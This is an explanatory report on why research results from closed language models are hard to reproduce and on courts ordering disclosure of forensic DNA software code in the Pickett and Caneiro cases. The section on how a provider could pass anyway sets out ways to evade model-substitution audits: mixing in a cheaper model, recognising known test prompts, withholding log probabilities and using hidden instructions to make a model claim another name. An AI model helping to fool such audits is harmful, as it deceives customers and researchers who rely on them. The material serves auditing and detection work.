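The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. A server handles requests from many customers together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on how many requests are in the batch. No customer can see or control how many others are using the server. The routines that language models use to produce text almost never depend on which of a graphics chip's parallel cores finishes first, though many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order. The same batch of requests gives the same numbers every time.

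To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). This produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two replies differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts, so the replies can easily diverge further.

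The company then rewrote the routines so that they always add in the same order, however many requests arrive together. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the first version of the fix took 55 and an improved version took 42. The engineers had not worked much on speed, so the gap may well shrink. But only whoever runs the server can install the fix, so a customer of a closed model can't.

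*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answer. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the working that follows and raise or lower the model's measured accuracy.

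### Updates, hidden instructions and withdrawal

Random variation in the labels tends to average out over 10,000 interview answers, but the effect of a change to the model may not, because it can shift many labels in the same direction.

Companies do not always intend such changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, give the example of bugs in Anthropic's servers that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Nobody detected the bugs for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, rogue employees or bad updates altered Grok's hidden instructions on the social network X three times. A researcher collecting data during one of those periods would have had no reason to suspect anything.

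The best-known model to be withdrawn is Codex, an OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into program code. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that named Codex in their abstracts, and described this as an undercount. After protests, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex, but it decided whom to accept and offered access only for a limited, unspecified time. It advised everyone else to move to GPT-3.5, which did not help anyone who wanted to check an old result. If a repeat on GPT-3.5 failed, nobody could tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models behaved differently.

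### Which kinds of study suffer

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) sort these difficulties into three problems and work out which kinds of research each one undermines.

A name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to more than one version of a model. OpenAI has released three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the one that users get by default can change. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so outsiders can no longer test them to find out why their results differed.

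It is hard to tell which part of a closed AI product is responsible for a reply, because the product may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and a memory of the user's earlier conversations as well as the model. For example, one company's chatbot may do arithmetic better than another's because it has a better model or because it can use a calculator.

The information restriction problem is that users see a model's text but usually not the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher who can see the probabilities can test whether the model has some grasp of the physical world by checking that it rates "leaves" as more likely than "water", even if neither is its first choice. With a closed model, the researcher has to ask which word makes more sense, which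 is a different test and favours large models with a lot of training in answering questions.

| What the study claims | Is a closed model enough? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Some system can do this task | Yes | Nothing |
| This solution, which anyone can verify, is correct | Yes | Nothing |
| This model behaves in a certain way | Only in principle | Versioning |
| This model does better than that one | Only in principle | Versioning and credit assignment |
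| This is why the model behaves as it does, judging by its outputs | Only in principle | All three |
| This is how the model works inside | No | Outsiders cannot see its internal states |

The Riemann proof belongs in the second row. "Only in principle" means that a company could remove the obstacle, for instance by keeping old versions available.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that better reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model, because the three problems also affect the evidence for that performance. The sociologist can partly get round this by trying a closed and an open-weight model on a few hundred answers that she has labelled by hand. She would then know which did better on her own material that month.

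Their analysis covers studies that draw conclusions about models. The sociologist wants to draw a conclusion about the people she interviewed, so she does not need the chatbot to behave the same way next year. Her labels are already in a file, and anyone with the interviews can check them by hand. The versioning problem would matter if she wrote that the chatbot labels moods with 92% accuracy, because a colleague who relied on that figure a year later might be using a different system.

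In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) call on psychologists to prioritise open models and to standardise what they report about the models they use.

### Testing for a change or a swap

Researchers usually reach a commercial model through an API, a connection that lets their programs send requests and receive replies. Each provider's address for a given model is called an endpoint. Many providers sell access to the same open-weight models. A provider can save money by running a smaller model than it advertises, or a quantised one, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits.

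Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the replies. It works as follows.

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. The tester collects about ten replies to each prompt from the endpoint and another ten from a reference, which can be the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. That makes 250 replies from each.
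3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the reference sample (A), for pairs within the endpoint's sample (B), and for pairs with one reply from each (C). The statistic is A + B − 2C.
5. The program shuffles all the replies into two arbitrary groups and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

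The statistic includes the average agreement within each sample because replies vary even when they come from the same model. Suppose two reference replies agree on average at 15 of 50 positions. If the endpoint runs the same model, its replies will also agree with each other and with the reference replies at about 15 positions, so the statistic will be about 15 + 15 − 30 = 0. If the endpoint's replies agree with each other at 17 positions but with the reference replies at only 12, the statistic is 15 + 17 − 24 = 8.

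The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had altered, for example by quantising them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. When they replaced a model with an entirely different one, the test detected the change every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%.

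They then tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints that nine providers ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Replies from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and on one task the replies from its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. The test doesn't identify the cause, which might be quantisation, a bug or a setting that the provider ignored. All the endpoints run by Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The researchers released their code, so others can repeat the audit.

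A tester of a closed model has no published weights to use as a reference, but there are two substitutes. One is the developer's own endpoint, which can expose a reseller serving a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran Gao and colleagues' test on three unofficial resellers and found that one sold models as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 that differed from the official ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also takes its reference fingerprints from endpoints, for 16 models including versions of Claude and GPT. The other substitute is earlier output from the same endpoint, which can reveal a change. Neither can show that the developer was running the model it described.

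Catching a change soon after it happens requires frequent testing, which gets expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper method for endpoints that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Every hour they sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities of the last 24 replies with those of the 24 before. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs 14 cents a year, while running Model Equality Testing every hour costs $146.

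Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not answer, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server hardware. It also needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

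In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues developed a test that detects changes to a model using only its text output. It uses prompts where the two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then returns the same token every time. To find such prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the endpoints they tried. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

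### How a provider could pass anyway

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a provider can hide that it has swapped in a cheaper model. It can send most requests to the advertised model and only some to the cheaper one, so that the mixture looks almost right. It can recognise the prompts of well-known tests and use the advertised model only for those. It can also stop returning log probabilities. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name, and even without one, a model can rarely report its own size or whether it runs in quantised form. Model Equality Testing also worked much less well for Cai and colleagues than for its inventors, with power below 20% against quantised versions of smaller models.

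A provider can also break a test without any sign of bad intent. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there. The test still worked on OpenAI's own API.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder for a provider to recognise, because it uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once. The tester also runs each prompt many times on a local copy of the advertised model, scores all the replies by how predictable their words are to that model, and notes where the provider's reply ranks. If the provider runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the provider's setup differs in some way from the local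 copy.

But honest providers also differ from one another. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own standing instructions, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the two earlier tests so that they would not flag honest providers for these choices. In its main comparison, with 200 requests, neither adjusted test ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of its replies.

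The paper's own test relies on the fact that a setting such as temperature affects every reply, while replacing the model for only some requests affects only those replies. It measures how improbable each reply is under the advertised model, finds the temperature at which the replies as a whole look normal, and counts those that still stand out. With the same 200 requests and 10% of replies replaced, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. It did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one such combination it detected the substitution no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions in 79% of audits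 with short replies and 99% of those with long ones.

A clear failure is good evidence that something differs, but a pass means little if the provider has a reason to cheat. Both tests designed for mixed replies need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware that can verify which model ran, but providers would have to adopt it.

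### Ways to keep a result repeatable

The most complete remedy is to use an open-weight model and keep a copy. A downloaded file does not change, and with software that always adds in the same order, a critic with the same type of hardware could reproduce the sociologist's labels exactly. She must run the copy herself or find a host she trusts, since most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in open-weight models hosted by somebody else. Large models need expensive machines, though the US National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers work with some large models for free. Open weights do not reveal the training data. If that data included the test questions, the model's score will be too high every time the test is repeated.

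Dated snapshots are the nearest thing to a fixed model that closed-model companies offer. A request for "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should always reach the same version, and Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in that snapshot between June and December 2025. But snapshots expire, and in 2023 OpenAI kept them for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil. Michaelov and colleagues want a company to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give some assurance that it is doing both. They knew of no company that did all three.

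A company can also promise to keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic did so in November 2025 for all its publicly released models, for as long as the company exists, so retirement need not be final. But stored weights help a critic only if someone will run them, and an exact repeat would also need the old hidden instructions, filters and server software. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, mentions calls to keep Claude Opus 3 running for the sake of research that used it, and argues that doing so goes against the developers' business interests. The cost might be tolerable if a company ran a retired model only occasionally, on archived prompts, to settle a dispute about a published result.

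Without any help from the company, authors can run the job many times and report the spread. Suppose the sociologist has the model label her 10,000 answers 20 times, and the share of "angry" answers is always between 30% and 32%. If the critic's runs in September give 31%, the finding has held up, even though hundreds of individual labels differ. If they give 40%, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the critic should suspect a change in the model or in how somebody prepared the data. Repeated runs do not reveal consistent errors. A model that labels sarcastic answers as cheerful will probably do so in all 20 runs.

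### What to record before the model disappears

In *Reproducibility in an AI World*, Vilhuber (2024), who checks the code and data behind papers for the American Economic Association's journals, tried to rerun a script that an economist had published the year before. The script asked a dated version of GPT-4 for 20 points about AI and inequality. It did not list the software versions it needed, and it stopped because OpenAI's software library had dropped a command it used. After Vilhuber fixed these problems, the model's list began much like the original, with job losses and the concentration of wealth, but went on to different points. Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with AI, and the original author could have prevented them with a few lines of documentation.

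Vilhuber recommends that authors record the exact versions of the model and software, never "latest", keep all prompts, settings, intermediate replies and logs, and deposit all of this in an academic archive, because commercial model-sharing sites do not promise to preserve anything. In July 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, which a group of researchers agreed on to make such reporting more uniform.

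Once a company has withdrawn a model, the model's name and a date only help a critic rule out comparisons with later systems. The following records are far more useful to her.

| What the sociologist keeps | What a critic can do with it later |
|---|---|
| The interview answers exactly as she sent them, with the full prompt | Find missing or garbled text, or wording that pushed the model towards one label |
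| Every raw reply, including refusals and failed requests | Check how she turned replies into labels and whether she dropped any |
| The labels from all 20 runs | See which answers the model was unsure about and whether the result depends on them |
| A random sample that people labelled without seeing the model's labels | Estimate the error rate, and check whether it is higher for some groups of people |
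| Ten replies to each of 25 fixed test prompts, collected in the same week | Test whether an endpoint that still carries the same name has changed |
| The same analysis with an open-weight model, and a copy of that model | Rerun at least one version of the study in full |

The test prompts in the fifth row are the reference sample for Gao and colleagues' test. The sociologist can collect this sample for less than a dollar, but only while the model is still running. The hand-labelled sample is probably the most valuable item. If a critic finds that the model confused sadness with anger among older people, they can use the hand-labelled sample to correct for the error and check whether the conclusion still holds.

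If the interviews are confidential, the sociologist may be able to show some of this only to people who agree to keep them confidential. A record can also be complete and still false, as Brandes pointed out, because a dishonest author could write a log file without calling the model. An archive that stamps the files with a date makes it harder to invent them after a critic has asked questions.

Even with all these records, the critic can't find out how the withdrawn model would have answered a differently worded prompt. Only the sociologist could have tested that, so she should try a few reasonable alternative wordings while the model is still available and archive those results too, including any that weaken her conclusion.

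## What happens when a court opens secret forensic software to the defence?

Unlike the sociologist, who could choose her own model and decide what to record, a defendant in a criminal trial has to deal with whatever program the prosecution's laboratory used. The company that makes the program may refuse to show anyone the code, but a judge can order it to do so. The judge usually also issues a protective order, under which a party can see confidential material but anyone who discloses it or uses it for another purpose can be punished. Judges often do this in patent disputes, and they have let plaintiffs in copyright suits inspect AI training data in a similar way. It is less common in criminal cases, but outsiders have read the code of a breathalyser and of two programs that interpret DNA.

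### How a mixed sample becomes a number

Forensic laboratories compare people's DNA at places called loci, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one number from each parent, so a person might have a 9 and a 10 at one locus. The laboratory's instrument shows each number as a peak on a chart. If the sample holds plenty of DNA from one person, an analyst can read the numbers off the chart. But a swab from a gun may hold traces of several people whose peaks overlap. Some peaks may be missing because there was too little DNA, and copying the DNA for analysis adds small false peaks, known as stutter.

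Probabilistic genotyping programs model these effects and calculate how strongly the peaks point to a suspect. Two of the best known are TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) developed with a forensic laboratory in South Australia. The programs produce a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing these peaks if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead.

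Suppose that, after allowing for the victim's DNA, one locus shows a peak at 10 and a smaller one at 9. The other contributor may have a 9 and a 10, or two 10s, in which case the peak at 9 is stutter. The program estimates that peaks like these would appear with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In the population, 4% of people have a 9 and a 10, 3% have two 10s, and nobody else could have produced these peaks. The suspect has a 9 and a 10, so if he contributed, the probability of the peaks is 0.6. If an unknown person did, it is 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.03. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.03 = 20. The program multiplies the ratios from different loci, so ten loci like this one would give about 10 trillion.

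If 1,000 other people could equally well have left the DNA, the odds that the suspect left it start at 1 to 1,000, and a ratio of 20 raises them to only 1 to 50. The ratio does not mean that he is 20 times as likely as not to have left it. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, made this kind of mistake in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) when it described the ratio as comparing the probability that the suspect contributed with the probability that someone else did.

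The result depends heavily on the program's assumptions. If it overestimated stutter and used 0.6 instead of 0.2 for a person with two 10s, the ratio at this locus would be 14 instead of 20. Over ten loci, the combined ratio would be about 350 billion instead of 10 trillion. A jury would probably find either figure damning, and nobody could tell from the figure alone that something was wrong.

TrueAllele and STRmix analyse DNA using statistical equations that people chose, not a trained neural network, so a reviewer can in principle compare their code with the published method line by line. A reviewer could not check the weights of a neural network, such as a face-recognition system, in this way. But the main disputes over DNA software would also arise with neural networks: whether the defence's expert may run the program, which version the laboratory used, whether anyone tested it on similar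 samples, and what the expert may say afterwards.

### The request for TrueAllele's code

In April 2017 two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man a few blocks away and found two guns and a ski mask along their route. Traditional analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of the DNA on the mask. The samples from the guns were too poor for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, which used its TrueAllele software to link Pickett to a revolver as well as the mask. The company could not link the other man to any of the samples.

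Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and designed TrueAllele, testified for the prosecution at a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough for trial. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of tests, bugs and changes. Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret in a market where at least ten other groups had similar software. He said that the method was already published, that more than thirty studies had validated the program, and that people could test it online. The code has about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish.

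Cybergenetics did offer to let a defence expert look at the code. The defence proposed its own terms.

| | Cybergenetics's first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the code | One defence expert with no stake in competing software | Lawyers and experts who agree to the order and have no stake in competing software |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | None specified |
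| Notes | By hand only, and handed to the company afterwards | Typed notes, with extracts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Tools | A computer for viewing only | A separate computer with the software the expert needs |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |

The prosecution later dropped some conditions, including the demand for the expert's notes, and offered a viewing at its own office. It kept the million-dollar penalty and the rule about handwriting, and wanted the defence to take out $3 million in insurance. Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer who advised the defence, said he could not inspect the program rigorously without running it, or without consulting specialists in biology and statistics. The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020.

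In February 2021 the Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant facing evidence from novel software of this kind may see the code and the development records under a protective order if he shows a "particularized need". A judge deciding whether he has shown one should consider four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the disclosure, including support from an expert
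2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for instance with a protective order
4. anything else particular to the case.

Pickett met the test. Adams had explained in a 24-page statement what he needed and why, and the request listed the materials in detail. On how to protect the code, the judges pointed to a federal court in northern California that handles very valuable patent cases. Its model order includes no automatic financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. The judges also used Perlin's own estimate against the prosecution. If reading the code took more than eight years, a supervised visit with pen and paper would be of little use.

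The most important part of the ruling concerns the validation studies. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president had distinguished whether the method used by these programs is scientifically valid (the validity check) from whether the software carries it out correctly (the computation check). Of 36 studies of TrueAllele, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the other. None of the studies examined the code. Upturn, an organisation that works on technology and justice, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited, so nobody had done a version check either.

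Eighteen courts had already refused defendants access to TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards", because the earliest had relied on Perlin's view that validation studies are the best test and on two studies he had co-written, and many later courts had simply cited that first ruling.

The appellate judges sent the case back and told the trial judge to have the code disclosed under a protective order and then finish the hearing. Their ruling settled only access to the code. They did not find any error in TrueAllele, and they accepted that faults in other programs did not prove that it had any.

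### What earlier reviews had found

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered Draeger to let independent reviewers examine the code of its Alcotest breathalyser. According to a defence lawyers' association that took part in *Pickett*, the reviewers found two errors that affected how prosecutors had used the results. A breathalyser is easier to check than a DNA program, because a blood test shows how much alcohol the driver really had in his body.

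The clearest case for code review is the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The office fought to keep the code secret until a federal judge ordered it to give the defence access. Adams then found that FST left a locus out of the calculation whenever certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The program did not warn users, and neither the published papers nor the validation records mentioned the omission. Because FST multiplies the ratios for each locus, dropping one that points away from the suspect with a ratio of 0.1 makes the total ten times larger.

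The Appellate Division concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt, and cited a suggestion that somebody had added the step after a validation study. If so, the studies had tested a different program from the one the laboratory was using. Either way, FST had passed several validation studies without anyone outside the medical examiner's office noticing the change. The office later phased the program out.

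The evidence on STRmix is more mixed. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error in the program had affected criminal cases. The error, which STRmix's makers call a "miscode", had been there since 2012. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, computer scientists who advised the court in *Pickett*, wrote that it affected 60 cases and that the laboratory had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of them.

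Near the start of its opinion, the court says analysts discovered the errors after STRmix's makers had to reveal the code, but it later accepts the prosecution's account that testing revealed them before anyone found them by reading the code. It also refers to false results in 60 cases, but cites a newspaper report that the ratios in the original and corrected statements appeared to be the same. The Queensland errors are therefore good evidence that a validated program can contain an error for years, but poor evidence that a court has to open the code to find it. Adams also reviewed STRmix in 2015. He said he had found possible problems that harmed how it worked and that he could not have learned about from any other source.

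### Reading the code or testing the program

STRmix's developers argue that people outside court already find its errors. John Buckleton, one of them, says laboratory users caught all 13 miscodes published on the program's website. On this view, the errors were minor, as the matching ratios in Queensland suggest, and the developers published and corrected them. The matching ratios do not quite contradict Heimdahl and Matthews's 24 reissued results, since a laboratory may have to issue a corrected figure even when the change is too small to affect a case.

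The developers also think a program's results are better evidence than its code. A laboratory can mix DNA from people it knows, run the mixture through the program, and see whether it points to the right people. This tests the chemistry, the statistical model and the code together, whereas reading the code alone reveals nothing about the chemistry. Guidelines from an American working group on DNA methods call for such testing and do not require a code review.

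The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), a brief in a later case, presents the opposing argument that even many test samples exercise only part of what STRmix can do, because it performs millions of calculations or more to interpret a single sample. The brief adds that success on one sample does not guarantee success on a similar one. Heimdahl compared a crane with the software that manages the boats it lifts. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can certainly lift 10, but the software might fail on red boats, or on owners with long names, if the programmer forgot to account for them.

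The defence's strongest argument was that testing the software on samples with known contributors can reveal a false match more easily than a wrong number. If the suspect did contribute, likelihood ratios of 10,000 and 100,000 both count as successes. In the invented example, both 350 billion and 10 trillion would pass. Nobody can calculate the correct ratio by hand, and different reasonable assumptions give different ratios.

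Known samples can test more than the defence acknowledges. If a program is well calibrated, likelihood ratios of about 1,000 should turn up 1,000 times as often for people who contributed to a sample as for people who did not, and a laboratory with enough known samples can check whether they do. But nobody can check a ratio of 10 trillion this way, because it would take trillions of comparisons with people who did not contribute. A program that is well calibrated overall can also be badly wrong in an unusual case.

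A reviewer may find design choices that are not errors, and would still need evidence of how much they matter. When a repeat count may have dropped out of a sample, STRmix uses one stand-in, called Q, instead of considering every possible missing count. This makes the program faster but less accurate. The program also relies on random simulation, so according to its manual, no two analyses will give completely the same result. More simulation would reduce the variation but take longer, and the developers wanted STRmix to run on an ordinary laptop.

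It makes sense both to read the code and to test the program on known samples. Testing would have been a poor way to find FST's hidden step, because the program worked normally unless the frequencies crossed a threshold. A person reading the code could see the step in a single line. But no one can learn from the code how often STRmix wrongly includes someone when a sample holds only a trace of DNA.

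### The review of STRmix in the Caneiro case

In November 2018, emergency crews found four people dead, two of them children, at a burning house in Colts Neck, New Jersey. Prosecutors charged Paul Caneiro with the murders. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, analysed some of the DNA with version 2.5.11 of the STRmix software, and the state police laboratory used version 2.8.0. Caneiro's lawyers asked the court to exclude all these results.

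This time the defence saw the code. Adams reviewed the older version, and Paul Martin, another software engineer, also examined STRmix. According to the Public Defender, neither could debug the program or step through it (pause it after each instruction to see what it had calculated), so they never watched it process the samples in the case. They found no bugs, and Martin told the court that the code was "quite good".

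Both engineers were much more critical of the testing. Martin found no unit tests (which check one small piece of code at a time) in the older version and too few in the newer one. The developers claimed to have tested 85% of the code, but both engineers found this implausible and pointed out that it would have been easy to document. Buckleton conceded that the documentation "needs a step up". The defence argued that STRmix needed full verification and validation by independent engineers. This work can take up to half of a program's development budget, and the public defender could not pay for it.

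Adams refused to review the newer version, although he would have been paid for it. He testified that STRmix's supporters often cite the four or five reviews of its code, most of them his, as proof that it is reliable. He said the limits on those reviews had made them ineffective. He could not say so publicly because he had signed protective orders and ESR had threatened lawsuits. A protective order can protect a company from competitors by stopping an expert from copying its code. If the order also stops him from describing the limits of his review, it protects the company from criticism too, and the next defendant's expert has to start almost from nothing.

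On 6 March 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument, Judge Lemieux ruled in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) that the jury could hear the STRmix evidence. Since *Pickett*, New Jersey had broadened its test for scientific evidence in criminal cases beyond general acceptance by specialists, so he also considered the standards governing the method, its publication and peer review, and its testing and error rates. He found STRmix reliable in itself, as the two laboratories had set it up, and as applied to the samples in this case.

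The judge criticised the defence's computer scientists for calling a comprehensive review essential when none of them had completed one. He wrote that they had looked at the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further." He acknowledged that the prosecution still had to prove that STRmix was reliable, even if the defence had not proved it unreliable. But he would not exclude the evidence over possible faults that nobody had found.

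That is a reasonable position for a judge who has seen a lot of testing and no bug. It is less fair to blame the engineers for an incomplete review if they were not allowed to run the program properly. The two sides disagreed about who was responsible for these limits. The Public Defender called the question irrelevant, but it seems quite relevant because, after *Pickett*, a defendant in New Jersey can ask the judge for better terms. If Caneiro's lawyers could have obtained better terms and did not try, their complaint is much weaker.

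Anyone could have raised one of the defence's best objections without seeing the code, using only Bode's validation report and the case file. Bode had tested STRmix on its own samples before using it in real cases, but in every sample the smallest contributor supplied at least 25 trillionths of a gram of DNA and at least 5% of the mixture. Bode also had not tested mixtures from relatives, who are easier to confuse because they share many of the same numbers. The defence argued that some samples in the case were outside the range Bode had tested or close to its edge. Lemieux replied that none were beyond STRmix's capabilities, though some might deserve "a vigorous cross-examination".

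The trial began in January 2026. After about twenty days in court, the jury took less than five hours to convict Caneiro on every count. On 23 April, Lemieux denied him a new trial in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2026). The defence had complained, among other things, that the judge was hostile to its lead lawyer in front of the jury and had accepted a letter from the prosecution that the defence had not seen. The jury heard a great deal of other evidence and did not have to explain its decision, so the verdict is not evidence that the likelihood ratios were right.

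### A federal rule for machine evidence

In both New Jersey cases, experts testified about the software and the defence could question them. A prosecutor might instead call a police officer who ran a photograph through a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no American rule of evidence squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

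Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. A committee of judges and lawyers therefore proposed a new Rule 707 and released it for comment in August 2025. The first draft would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

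Critics disagreed about what was wrong with proposed Rule 707. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation objected that "machine-generated" was so vague that it could cover any computer printout. It also warned that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence, since it appeared to let parties do without an expert (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

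Other commentators wanted to wait until courts had a real problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already had one, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft that answers several of these objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. A party that offers AI output without an expert, where a human witness would need to be one, must show that the evidence:

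- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The party would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The rule would not apply to facts a court can accept without proof.

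Under an explanatory note, judges should consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and whether its output can be reproduced. They should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access, for instance through a research licence. If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result, but studies showing a low error rate can justify admitting it. A neural network's output could therefore be admitted even if nobody understands the network's weights.

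The draft would not give a defendant a right to see the code. It would have made no difference to Pickett or Caneiro, because it applies only in federal courts and both prosecutions called experts. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". This probably covers programs like STRmix, but a lawyer could dispute whether a likelihood ratio is any of these.

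On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment. It told its parent committee, which met on 3 and 4 June, that it wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the draft first and help decide whether the courts needed a rule at all. It scheduled a conference for this at its 15 October meeting in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Without a new rule, a federal judge can still apply an older one when the witness is the officer who pressed the button. Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". But Furman notes that this rule tests whether evidence is authentic, and that a party can satisfy it with much weaker proof than Rule 702 requires.

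## What can a person demand when a secret system has scored them?

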